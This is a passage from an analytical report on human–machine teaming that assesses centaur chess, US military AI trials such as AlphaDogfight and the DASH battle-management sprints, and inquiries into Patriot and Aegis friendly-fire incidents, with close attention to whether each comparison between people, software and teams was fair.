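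The participants helped most where the model had missed something. They raised orders after a jump in demand, expected blazers to sell poorly in summer, and noticed when deliveries had gone missing. The formula kept counting the missing units as on their way, and the model sometimes followed the formula. The participants and the model also scored about the same, at 0.466 and 0.482, and Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs gain when the person and the model are about equally good.

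How the team divided the work mattered as much as who was on it. When the person only gave guidance every four periods, the team did no better than the model alone. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could change this.

The "person alone" in this comparison already had the formula's help, so the experiment measures what a language model adds to a person with ordinary business software. That is the useful comparison for a company, but it doesn't show how an unaided person would have done. Three products are also a small sample of tasks, and the gain could shrink once a model can reliably detect a missing delivery.

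### Chess and the improving machine

Chess has the longest record of how human–machine teams perform as the machine improves. In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which each player uses a computer, and people called the player and computer together a centaur. In a later version, freestyle chess, players could use any programs and consult anyone.

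Eight large freestyle chess tournaments took place online between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes, according to a history that Ozymandias (2019) posted on a centaur chess forum. In the first, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters working with computers and human colleagues eliminated every opponent that relied mainly on a computer, but a little-known entrant called ZackS won. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes this as a period when centaurs (human–computer teams) outperformed both the best people and the best machines.

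Measurements of move quality are less clear. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers from the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. If the two groups had been equal, each would have held about half of the top places. Freestyle teams held 85 of the top 100 places for the share of moves that matched the 2013 program's choice, but slightly under half of the top places for smallest average error. The error comparison was somewhat unfair to the teams, because many of the computers with the smallest errors came from matches with more thinking time. Matching a later program's choices is also an indirect measure of good play. The data support the claim that teams were at least competitive with computers, but they don't establish a large lead.

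The advantage of having human help was already shrinking before the freestyle tournaments ended. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a program running on 32 processors, choosing its moves without human help, came first in the qualifying round of the sixth event. Only a few experienced human freestylers qualified.

How long people were needed in centaur chess depended on what they contributed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) says that they seldom added chess judgement of their own and usually decided which program to follow when several disagreed. In deferral terms, the person was the router. The post adds that for years the programs have been too strong for a person's choice to help. Programs now differ enough in style that choosing between them is worthwhile again, but another program makes the choice.

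*Modeling the Centaur* shows how a program can learn to do this. The paper pairs Leela, a strong chess engine, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, and trains a network to choose which of them makes each move. The network chose better than a chess expert did. This suggests that a weaker, human-like player can still find some moves worth using when a superhuman engine is available. But no person played in these teams, so the experiment is evidence for combining different styles of play, not for including a human player.

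Some correspondence players, who have days for each move, have argued that they still play better than their engines alone. To support this, they would need games against the same engines, running without human help and with equal computing time. Recent research is of little use here. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorted 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found human–AI collaboration among the less explored subjects.

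Chess fits the counting rule for overrides, which says that the more accurate the machine becomes, the more selective a person must be about overriding it. Chess is also especially hard for the person because the rules never change and both the person and the engine have full information about the board. In the inventory game, people gained partly by noticing things the model had missed in data available to both. Better models could remove that advantage, as better engines did in chess. An air-defence operator who hears a pilot on the radio has information that the software lacks, and a more accurate classifier does not make that information less useful. If engineers connected the radio to the software, the operator would lose that advantage, and the team would need a new test against the software alone.

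## Military trials that set people against software

Armed forces have trained operators and realistic simulators, so they could test a person, a program and a team on the same task. Since 2020 the US military has publicised several trials in which software matched or beat its own people, first at dogfighting and later at planning operations. Software beat a fighter pilot 5–0 in one trial, and in another it produced plans that were twice as likely to be usable as those of human crews. The value of such results depends on how the organisers set up the comparison.

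### Conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose an air force wants to find out whether its operators or a new program are better at labelling aircraft. A fair trial has to meet six conditions:

1. Both sides have the same information. If the software receives every aircraft's exact position and the operator gets a noisy radar picture, the trial mostly measures the value of good data.
2. Both sides have the same chance to prepare. If developers spend two weeks fitting the software to the test scenarios, the operators should be able to practise on similar ones.
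3. The organisers compare typical performers on both sides, or the best on both. The best of seven programs may beat an average crew even if the average program does not.
4. The task resembles the real job, including difficult conditions such as bad weather and jamming.
5. The score reflects an outcome that matters, such as how many attackers the battery stops and how many airliners it spares. Speed matters only if it changes that outcome.
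6. The organisers also measure the team, because separate scores for the two sides don't show how well they would do together.

These conditions are meant to remove the advantages that software has only in the trial. Software would still have fast reactions and a perfect memory in combat, so the conditions leave those in place.

### AlphaDogfight

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020 to prepare for a larger programme on trust in automated air combat. The task was a dogfight, in which two aircraft manoeuvre within sight of each other until one can shoot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one of the competing programs, explains that pilots must master these basic manoeuvres before moving on to missions such as escorting other aircraft. The program had learned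 several styles of flying, each specialised for one aspect of a fight, and switched between them as the fight developed.

DARPA (2020) lists eight entrants, including Lockheed Martin and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Heron Systems, a defence contractor from Maryland, won. According to the Center for Public Integrity, its program shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times. The program then won all five rounds against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who never fired a shot.

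C4ISRNET (2020) reports that the program had perfect information, whereas a real fighter has to find its opponent with sensors and can lose track of it in a turn. Banger did not have this information and had to follow his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. The weapon also suited a precise machine. Fortune (2020) describes it as essentially a laser beam, but a pilot with a real gun has to aim ahead to allow for the bullets' flight. The simulation favoured Banger in one respect, because the virtual aircraft pulled 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, without putting him under the great strain a pilot would feel in a real cockpit.

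Developers had built their programs for this contest, while Banger had watched the earlier rounds and had five attempts to beat the winning program. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* reports that he used hard turns to gain distance in the last round and survived longer. Five rounds are too few to tell whether he would eventually have won. If each round counts as an independent test, five wins out of five show with 95 percent confidence only that the program would win at least 55 percent of rounds under these conditions.

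Sandboxx also reports that Heron's program flew straight at its opponent, which would break pilots' training rules. Those rules don't apply in war, so this may be a real advantage. But a collision in a simulator destroys no aircraft, and an air force might not let a program risk one in real flight.

The performers were more fairly matched. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* identifies Banger as a recent graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, which selects top pilots. The best of eight programs therefore faced a very good human, although one pilot cannot represent all good pilots.

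Nobody flew with the program's help, so the trial did not test how people and AI work together. A DARPA office director still said that the outcome showed promise for "human-machine symbiosis". Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that other DARPA officials were more cautious during the broadcast, saying AI still had a long way to go before Air Force pilots would hand over control in combat.

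### Tests in real aircraft

In September 2023, an AI-controlled F-16 called the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. People aboard the X-62A could take control if necessary. The military called the test a success but did not disclose which aircraft won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*.

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, spent an hour in the X-62A on 2 May 2024. Defense One (2024) reports that its opponent was a "very good" pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the flight tested three versions of the AI in about 10 to 12 situations, and Kendall decided when the AI took over. The AI could simulate attacks with short-range missiles or the gun. Kendall called the result "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

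The opponent was well chosen, but there were too few engagements to measure a small difference. If the AI had won 6 of 12, its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 percent, and even that range depends on treating three different versions as one. Kendall's remark about less experienced pilots is a prediction, because the AI did not fly against one that day.

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter with a pilot aboard. The task was combat beyond visual range, which relies on sensors and long-range missiles and is closer to modern air combat than a dogfight with guns. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. Under this function allocation, the machine flies and the person releases the weapon. On one flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. The companies presented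 the flights as a demonstration. To show augmentation or synergy, they would also have to fly the same engagements with the pilot alone and with Centaur alone.

The US programme has since moved to another modified F-16. DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that the aircraft was testing AI models in flight with a human on the loop.

A comparison of pilots with and without AI support would also have to account for disuse. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes past DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched his assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. A trial that counted only flights with the assistant on would miss this problem.

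### Kendall's case for letting AI decide

After leaving office, Kendall drew a wider conclusion at a round table in July 2026. As Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports, he argued that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should let it decide. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make mistakes in combat, partly because they get tired and frightened.
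2. AI does not get tired or frightened.
3. If AI decides better than a person at their best, its lead will be larger when the person is tired or frightened.
4. The military should therefore let AI decide once it has good reason to be confident that AI is better.

He attached conditions. The military has to verify that the AI does exactly what its designers intended, under specific rules. Operators need training and a lot of practice, and simulations should record how well they use the software and whether their interventions are necessary.

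The standard in the third step is sensible and demanding. A program that is only better than an exhausted operator would not meet it. His flight is weak evidence that AI is close to meeting it. In 2024 he reported a roughly even fight against one pilot whose hours corresponded to the second-highest rating, but by 2026 he described the AI as at least as good at this kind of flying as the Air Force's best pilots.

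More importantly, the AI in a dogfight exercise has one opponent and can treat it as hostile, so it does not have to decide whom to kill. The air-defence operator's main problem is finding out whether an aircraft is hostile, and a program could fly perfectly without being able to do that. Kendall's other example is a soldier at a firing range who decides whether to shoot at pop-up targets. This does test identification, but the range's designers decide what a friend and an enemy look like, whereas a real enemy can imitate an airliner.

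The argument also compares only the person with the AI, and leaves out the two working as a team. In the invented air-defence example, Kendall's rule would give the decision to the software, even if a better display could make the team more accurate than either partner. His proposal to study interventions could correct this, because testers would learn whether operators are right more often than wrong when they intervene, and whether they prevent the most serious errors.

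Kendall responded in 2024 to the objection that a person should be responsible for a killing. He said the people who create, test and use a weapon remain responsible under the laws of armed conflict. He added that governments still had to work out how to hold them accountable, so his answer depends on rules that did not yet exist.

### The DASH experiments

Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces, for example by choosing which aircraft will attack a target. The US Air Force has tested AI for this work in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The series follows a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. At each of the three 2025 events, companies and military programmers wrote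 software for one function in the model, and battle managers tried it in a simulated conflict.

Scoring a plan is harder than scoring a dogfight because many plans can solve the same problem, and the organisers need someone to judge whether each would work.

### DASH 1: listing possible actions

The first event, in April 2025, tested software for identifying which actions are possible and permissible in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a military coding team wrote the software. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that US and Canadian battle managers first handled a scenario with their usual tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software.

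The event therefore tested people both alone and teamed with software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the event, said that the human–machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error" after about a week of coding.

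Cannon gives a speed for the team but an error rate only for the software. The team's error rate matters because a crew that decides seven times faster may also check less. If the person and the software were equally accurate, they would be more likely to do better together if they made mistakes on different problems, but equal error rates are no evidence that they do.

The order of the test also favours the software. The battle managers all worked without it first, so they had more practice with the simulation by the time they used the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change in speed, but it could explain a moderate change in accuracy. The organisers could separate the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

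### DASH 2: choosing a weapon

For the second event, in July 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon system for a target. The Department of War's article *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* says that the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the software on speed, quantity and quality. But the figures the officers published compare the software with people. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the Air Force's battle-management team, later gave The War Zone a more cautious account than the press statements.

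| | Press statements | General Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce options | Under 10 seconds; 16 times faster | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people |
| Number of options | 30 times more | 10, against 3 for people |
| Quality | Errors on par with people's | Some options not completely viable |

The figures are inconsistent. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to 8 seconds makes the process 120 times faster, and 10 options are only about three times as many as 3. According to the press statements, two companies also produced more than 6,000 solutions each for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. The speakers may have been describing different programs or different parts of the process. For example, a process 16 times faster than one lasting 16 minutes would take one minute, which could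 include the time a person needs to pick an option.

The two accounts of quality are compatible, because people also propose plans that don't work. Claude added that somebody has to find the bad options. In his example, the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would block its view. He therefore expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. He said two weeks had not been long enough to build in proper checks.

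The team is slower than the software alone because a person needs time to check the recommendations. The Department of War reports that one program's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and that a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 percent. If a battle manager worked down that program's ranked list, took two minutes to check each option and recognised every bad one, finding a valid option would take 1.4 checks on average, or about three minutes. That is much faster than 16 minutes but much slower than 8 seconds.

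The result also depends on how well people check the software's options. If the battle manager accepts every valid option and misses one bad option in five, about 92 percent of the chosen plans will be valid. This would be strong synergy if battle managers working alone also get about 70 percent right. If the battle manager misses every bad option, the team gets 70 percent, the same as the software alone.

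Some battle managers may miss many of the software's bad recommendations. The scenario included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities, and one sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone in his position may not notice that a recommendation misuses a destroyer's missiles. He also valued the software for suggesting options he would not have thought of, such as a space sensor in place of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. The software could therefore help most with unfamiliar systems, where users are least able to check its recommendations.

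To see how these effects balance, readers would need to know what share of the plans that people chose with the software's help were valid. The official article reports that the software was about as accurate as people, but gives no accuracy figure for people using the software.

### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48 percent

The third event, in September 2025, produced the series' best-known result. Six companies and a military team wrote software to generate courses of action, which are possible plans for, say, which aircraft and weapon to send against a target and by what route. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the software produced these plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

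Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the event, explained the figures in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. His account lets readers check the figures against the conditions for a fair comparison.

The 97 percent figure is for the best of several programs, while the 48 percent figure appears to describe human crews in general. Picking the best program after the test makes software look better, because the winner usually had some luck. If seven programs would each get 80 percent of plans right in the long run, and each produced 20 plans in the test, the top score would average about 91 percent. Such luck is far too small to explain a 49-point lead, but the other programs may have been much worse than the winner. An air force has reason to look at the best program, since that is the one it would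 buy. It should then test that program again on new problems and compare it with the best crews as well as the average one.

The crews were also working outside their usual field. The organisers gave them problems that involved several services, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal, and allowed one hour. Most participants had trained for Air Force air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

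Ohlund wanted problems like these because he expects future wars to require forces from several services to work together. If he is right, the unfamiliar task is representative, and the crews' low score suggests a gap in their training. But an air force that expected such problems would train its crews for them, so 48 percent may be a poor guide to how people with that training would score. The organisers could test this by giving the same problems to officers who regularly plan joint operations.

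Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's aims and tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. The company behind the 97 percent figure had converted all the data to a common format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written parts for its program. The crews, however, had to read the documents, and many forgot or misremembered details under time pressure.

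Perfect recall is a fair advantage, since software would have it in war too. The manual preparation is fair only if somebody could do it in time during an operation. The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from planning and how much from looking things up. A crew with a well-organised, searchable version of the briefing might have scored far above 48 percent without any AI-generated plans. Baek and colleagues' inventory experiment included such a comparison.

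The simulation also did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced some effects by hand, such as closing an airfield. Claude gave weather as the example of why some recommendations failed in the previous event. The winning program may have learned to handle clouds, but the 97 percent figure is weak evidence of this if few of the problems involved clouds.

Viability is a better measure than a count of options, because a plan that would fail is worthless however fast it arrives. But it is only a minimum standard, since two plans can both be viable even if one would probably lose three aircraft and the other none. The organisers could run each plan through a combat simulation and compare targets destroyed and aircraft lost. The judges should not know whether a person or a program wrote a plan, because enthusiasm or distrust could affect their scores.

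Because of these problems, the 49-point gap is a poor estimate of how much better software plans than people. The result is stronger evidence that software with well-prepared data can turn a long, unfamiliar briefing into workable plans much faster than a crew can. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' programs was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

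Operators also worked with the software during the event. According to DVIDS, a lieutenant used some of its outputs as a starting point and called them "80% solutions", meaning that they needed more work. Her figure is not comparable to the 97 percent, which is the share of the best program's plans that were viable. No published figure shows how good the plans were after operators had worked on them. If a crew took 100 of the best program's plans and repaired the three bad ones, it would still improve on the software as long as it spoiled no more than two of the others. That might be difficult for crews who write viable plans only about half the time. They could also improve plans that were already viable, but a score based on viability alone would not show it.

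### MASH and the July 2026 event

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three functions in an event called MASH. One program recommended actions, the next matched weapons to them, and the last added any support the plan needed. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that six companies and a military team took part, and that Space Force personnel used the software alongside Air Force battle managers for the first time.

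Joining programs can multiply their errors. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent. A person who checks after each step could stop an error before it spreads, while a person who sees only the finished plan may have trouble finding where it went wrong. MASH could have measured both arrangements, which would have helped designers decide where to put the human check.

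The public evidence from MASH is more limited than that from the 2025 events. In the official article, a captain said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could complete five or six. This is one participant's estimate, and his team had gained a week's experience in the meantime. The head of the research team also reported, without giving figures, a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, after operators had helped developers improve the software. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

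Another two-week DASH event followed in July 2026. In Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, Henley describes the task as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley reports that the research laboratory's software assessed runs in real time, some with the companies' programs and some without. This design is suitable for measuring augmentation, but the article gives no results from either kind of run.

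Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the data confirmed that battle managers face the same mental challenges in air and space. She also said that a good human–machine team can free up an operator's attention. The freed attention could improve decisions, or the operator could become less aware of what is going on, as in some of the experiments on degrees of automation. The laboratory could find out which happens by measuring operators' situation awareness during the runs.

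### What the events measured about teams

The five events compare as follows:

| Event | People tested without the software? | People tested with it? | Published result for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Faster, according to participants; no accuracy figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Yes | Operators used it | No score for finished plans |
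| MASH, May 2026 | An earlier run without it, by one captain's account | Yes | The captain's estimate of five or six times as many tasks |
| DASH, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No figures |

The evidence for augmentation is fairly good for speed, because the differences are large and in the same direction across the reports, but much weaker for quality. None of the published results establishes synergy. Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human–machine teams "will be able to outperform" any person or machine working alone. This is a forecast, and it is contrary to the average result of the pooled experiments on generative AI, so the Air Force would need its own measurements to show that battle management is an exception.

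The officers' terms can obscure what kind of team they tested. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund calls a person "on the loop" if the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes the final decision. Under the usual definition for weapons, that person is "in the loop". Ohlund's distinction is about who develops the options, and it is worth keeping because someone who has helped to build a plan may be better at spotting its faults.

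The public results come from press statements and interviews. The Air Force Research Laboratory's web page on the series lists news articles, but there appears to be no public technical report with the number of plans, the scoring rules or the range of scores. The data may well exist, since the Department of War says human-performance researchers recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork at DASH 2. Some details could be sensitive, but the events used unclassified scenarios, which should make it easier to publish at least the scores.

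The Air Force could get all three scores from its existing events at little extra cost. It already tests battle managers with and without the software, and the software can log its first choice for every problem. Judges could then score the person's plan, the software's first choice and the team's final plan without knowing which was which. The log would also show how often battle managers were right to reject the software's first choice.

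## Investigations of air-defence accidents

Combat crews also have to accept or reject what their software reports, but investigators usually examine those decisions closely only when they end badly. Several well-documented cases involve the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and the US Navy's Aegis, a similar system on ships.

### How Patriot and Aegis identify a target

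The radar detects an object and the computer follows it as a track. The operator or the computer then identifies the track from its position, speed, course and electronic emissions, and from its transponder's coded reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. As with the soldiers' helmet transponders, the lack of a reply does not prove that the target is hostile.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the settings of the two systems:

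| Task | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Labels each track |
| Identify automatically | Automatic identification | Rules that query IFF, label tracks or remove false ones | Works from the computer's labels |
| Engage with approval | Semi-automatic | Auto SM | Orders each shot at the threats the computer finds |
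| Engage with a veto | Automatic | Auto-Special | Can stop a shot that the system would otherwise fire |

Identification and engagement have separate automation settings. An operator who approves every shot is in the loop, but may still depend on the computer's identification of the target to justify firing.

Whether a crew uses automatic engagement often depends on how much time it has. A ballistic missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second, for example, covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

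Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains why Patriot's automatic mode was risky. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. Patriot's engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to misidentify a track, and the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. Crews first used it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army had great confidence in the mode after the war, although scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

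### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base. Both crew members died. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They queried the track's IFF and got no answer. The track met all the computer's criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

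The inquiry traced the mistake to several earlier decisions and faults:

- Programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world. The inquiry thought narrower criteria, based on the threat from Iraq, would have been better. A Tornado starting its descent fitted the broad ones.
- The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
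- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. When the ministry calls the battery "autonomous", it means this isolation and not the automatic firing mode.
- The planners who set the Tornado's route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

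The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general types of threat but included little on recognising false alarms. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting might have killed them if the target had been a real missile, and they had no independent way to check.

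Accounts of the firing mode differ. Hawley's history implies that the batteries were in automatic mode, while Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode. The British summary describes a decision by the crew, which would mean that a person was in the loop and approved a wrong label.

The American and British inquiries also weighed the causes differently. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry counted the transponder as one of several contributory factors, which also included Patriot's criteria, rules and training.

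### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

Shortly afterwards, a US F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery's radar, but nobody was hurt. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the Patriot system had targeted the aircraft first. The Defense Science Board (2005), in its review of Patriot's performance in the war, says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

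A radar was tracking the F-16, and the mistake was about whose radar it was. The incident also shows that one team's misidentification can lead another team to make one. Aircrews who learn that friendly batteries may fire at them have more reason to treat any radar signal as a threat.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

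On 2 April 2003, the system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley says this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare for a possible shot, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired once it was ready. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

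This was a mode error, like the one on the Airbus near Strasbourg. "Ready" meant preparation in semi-automatic mode and permission to fire in automatic mode. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A display with the warning "making a launcher ready will fire at this track" might have prevented the shot.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. How to prevent such an accident depends on whether the computer mislabelled the jet or showed a false track. A working IFF reply could have corrected a mislabelled jet, but a false track has no transponder, so a query would get no answer, as with a real missile.

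### Two diagnoses

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. The board identified three weaknesses behind the attacks on friendly forces. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks well enough to give crews a common picture. Patriot's operating rules, displays and software also suited a heavy missile attack, but the enemy fired only a few missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

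The third weakness makes the first worse. Suppose that 2 percent of friendly flights failed to answer an IFF query, a figure invented for illustration. There would then have been 820 silent friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, a ratio of about 91 to 1. Silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the decision depended heavily on the flight path, which the computer judged by very broad criteria.

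After the incidents, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had trusted the system naively, trained its crews too little, and failed to recognise that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand. After 1991, the Army had used less experienced crews and trained them for less time. Crews qualified by performing drills by rote, so they had little practice at judging whether a label was plausible. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules on human control.

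The Defense Science Board and Hawley both call for more capable crews, but they differ on how much that can achieve. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews need to learn when to question the system by practicing on difficult cases, but he thinks people are so poor at monitoring for long periods and intervening suddenly that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial plants. The F/A-18 case supports Hawley's caution, because the second look added a human control but did not prevent the shot.

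Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because operators who insisted on checking each shot could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack. But the same battery may need automatic fire during such an attack and close supervision an hour later, when most of the tracks are friendly aircraft.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. The crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

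The crew believed a military aircraft was descending, but the official inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft.

In Kuwait, the crew believed incorrect information from the computer. The computer on the Vincennes showed the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew misread it. Training operators to be more sceptical of the computer could have helped the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. A better safeguard for the airliner would have been software that compared the crew's reports with the track and warned them that an aircraft they called "descending" was gaining height. Fitts and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring of people by machines in 1951.

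Misreading a display is different from distrusting it, although Kahn and colleagues present the case as harm from a bias against automation. The crew could not have rejected the computer's information without first taking it in. Kahn and colleagues also mention later Navy research that pointed to the design of the Aegis interface and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits an existing belief. A crew that already expected an attack could have missed the altitude trend without having any opinion about the computer's reliability. Calling the machine right is also too simple given its interface, because correct data are of little use if a crew under attack cannot read them quickly.

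### How the Army and the Navy use similar systems

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army and the Navy because the two services' systems offer nearly the same settings. The Army favoured the computer's decisions by making automatic mode the default and training crews to trust the system. In the Navy, which favoured its sailors' decisions, several qualified people help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to have friendly aircraft look at a silent contact if possible.

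The comparison is good evidence that an organisation's rules and training affect how people use a system, since the technology is so similar. It cannot show which approach is safer, because the services defend different things and the study has no count of how many tracks each one identified correctly. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident and may reflect its lessons.

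The two approaches could even lead to the same decision to fire. The manual required the crew to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. A ship's crew following that rule would also have treated the Tornado, which sent no reply, as hostile.

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen. Both people aboard the jet ejected and survived. A second missile from the ship passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working. The ship's data link had also dropped out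 many times. The crew had reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

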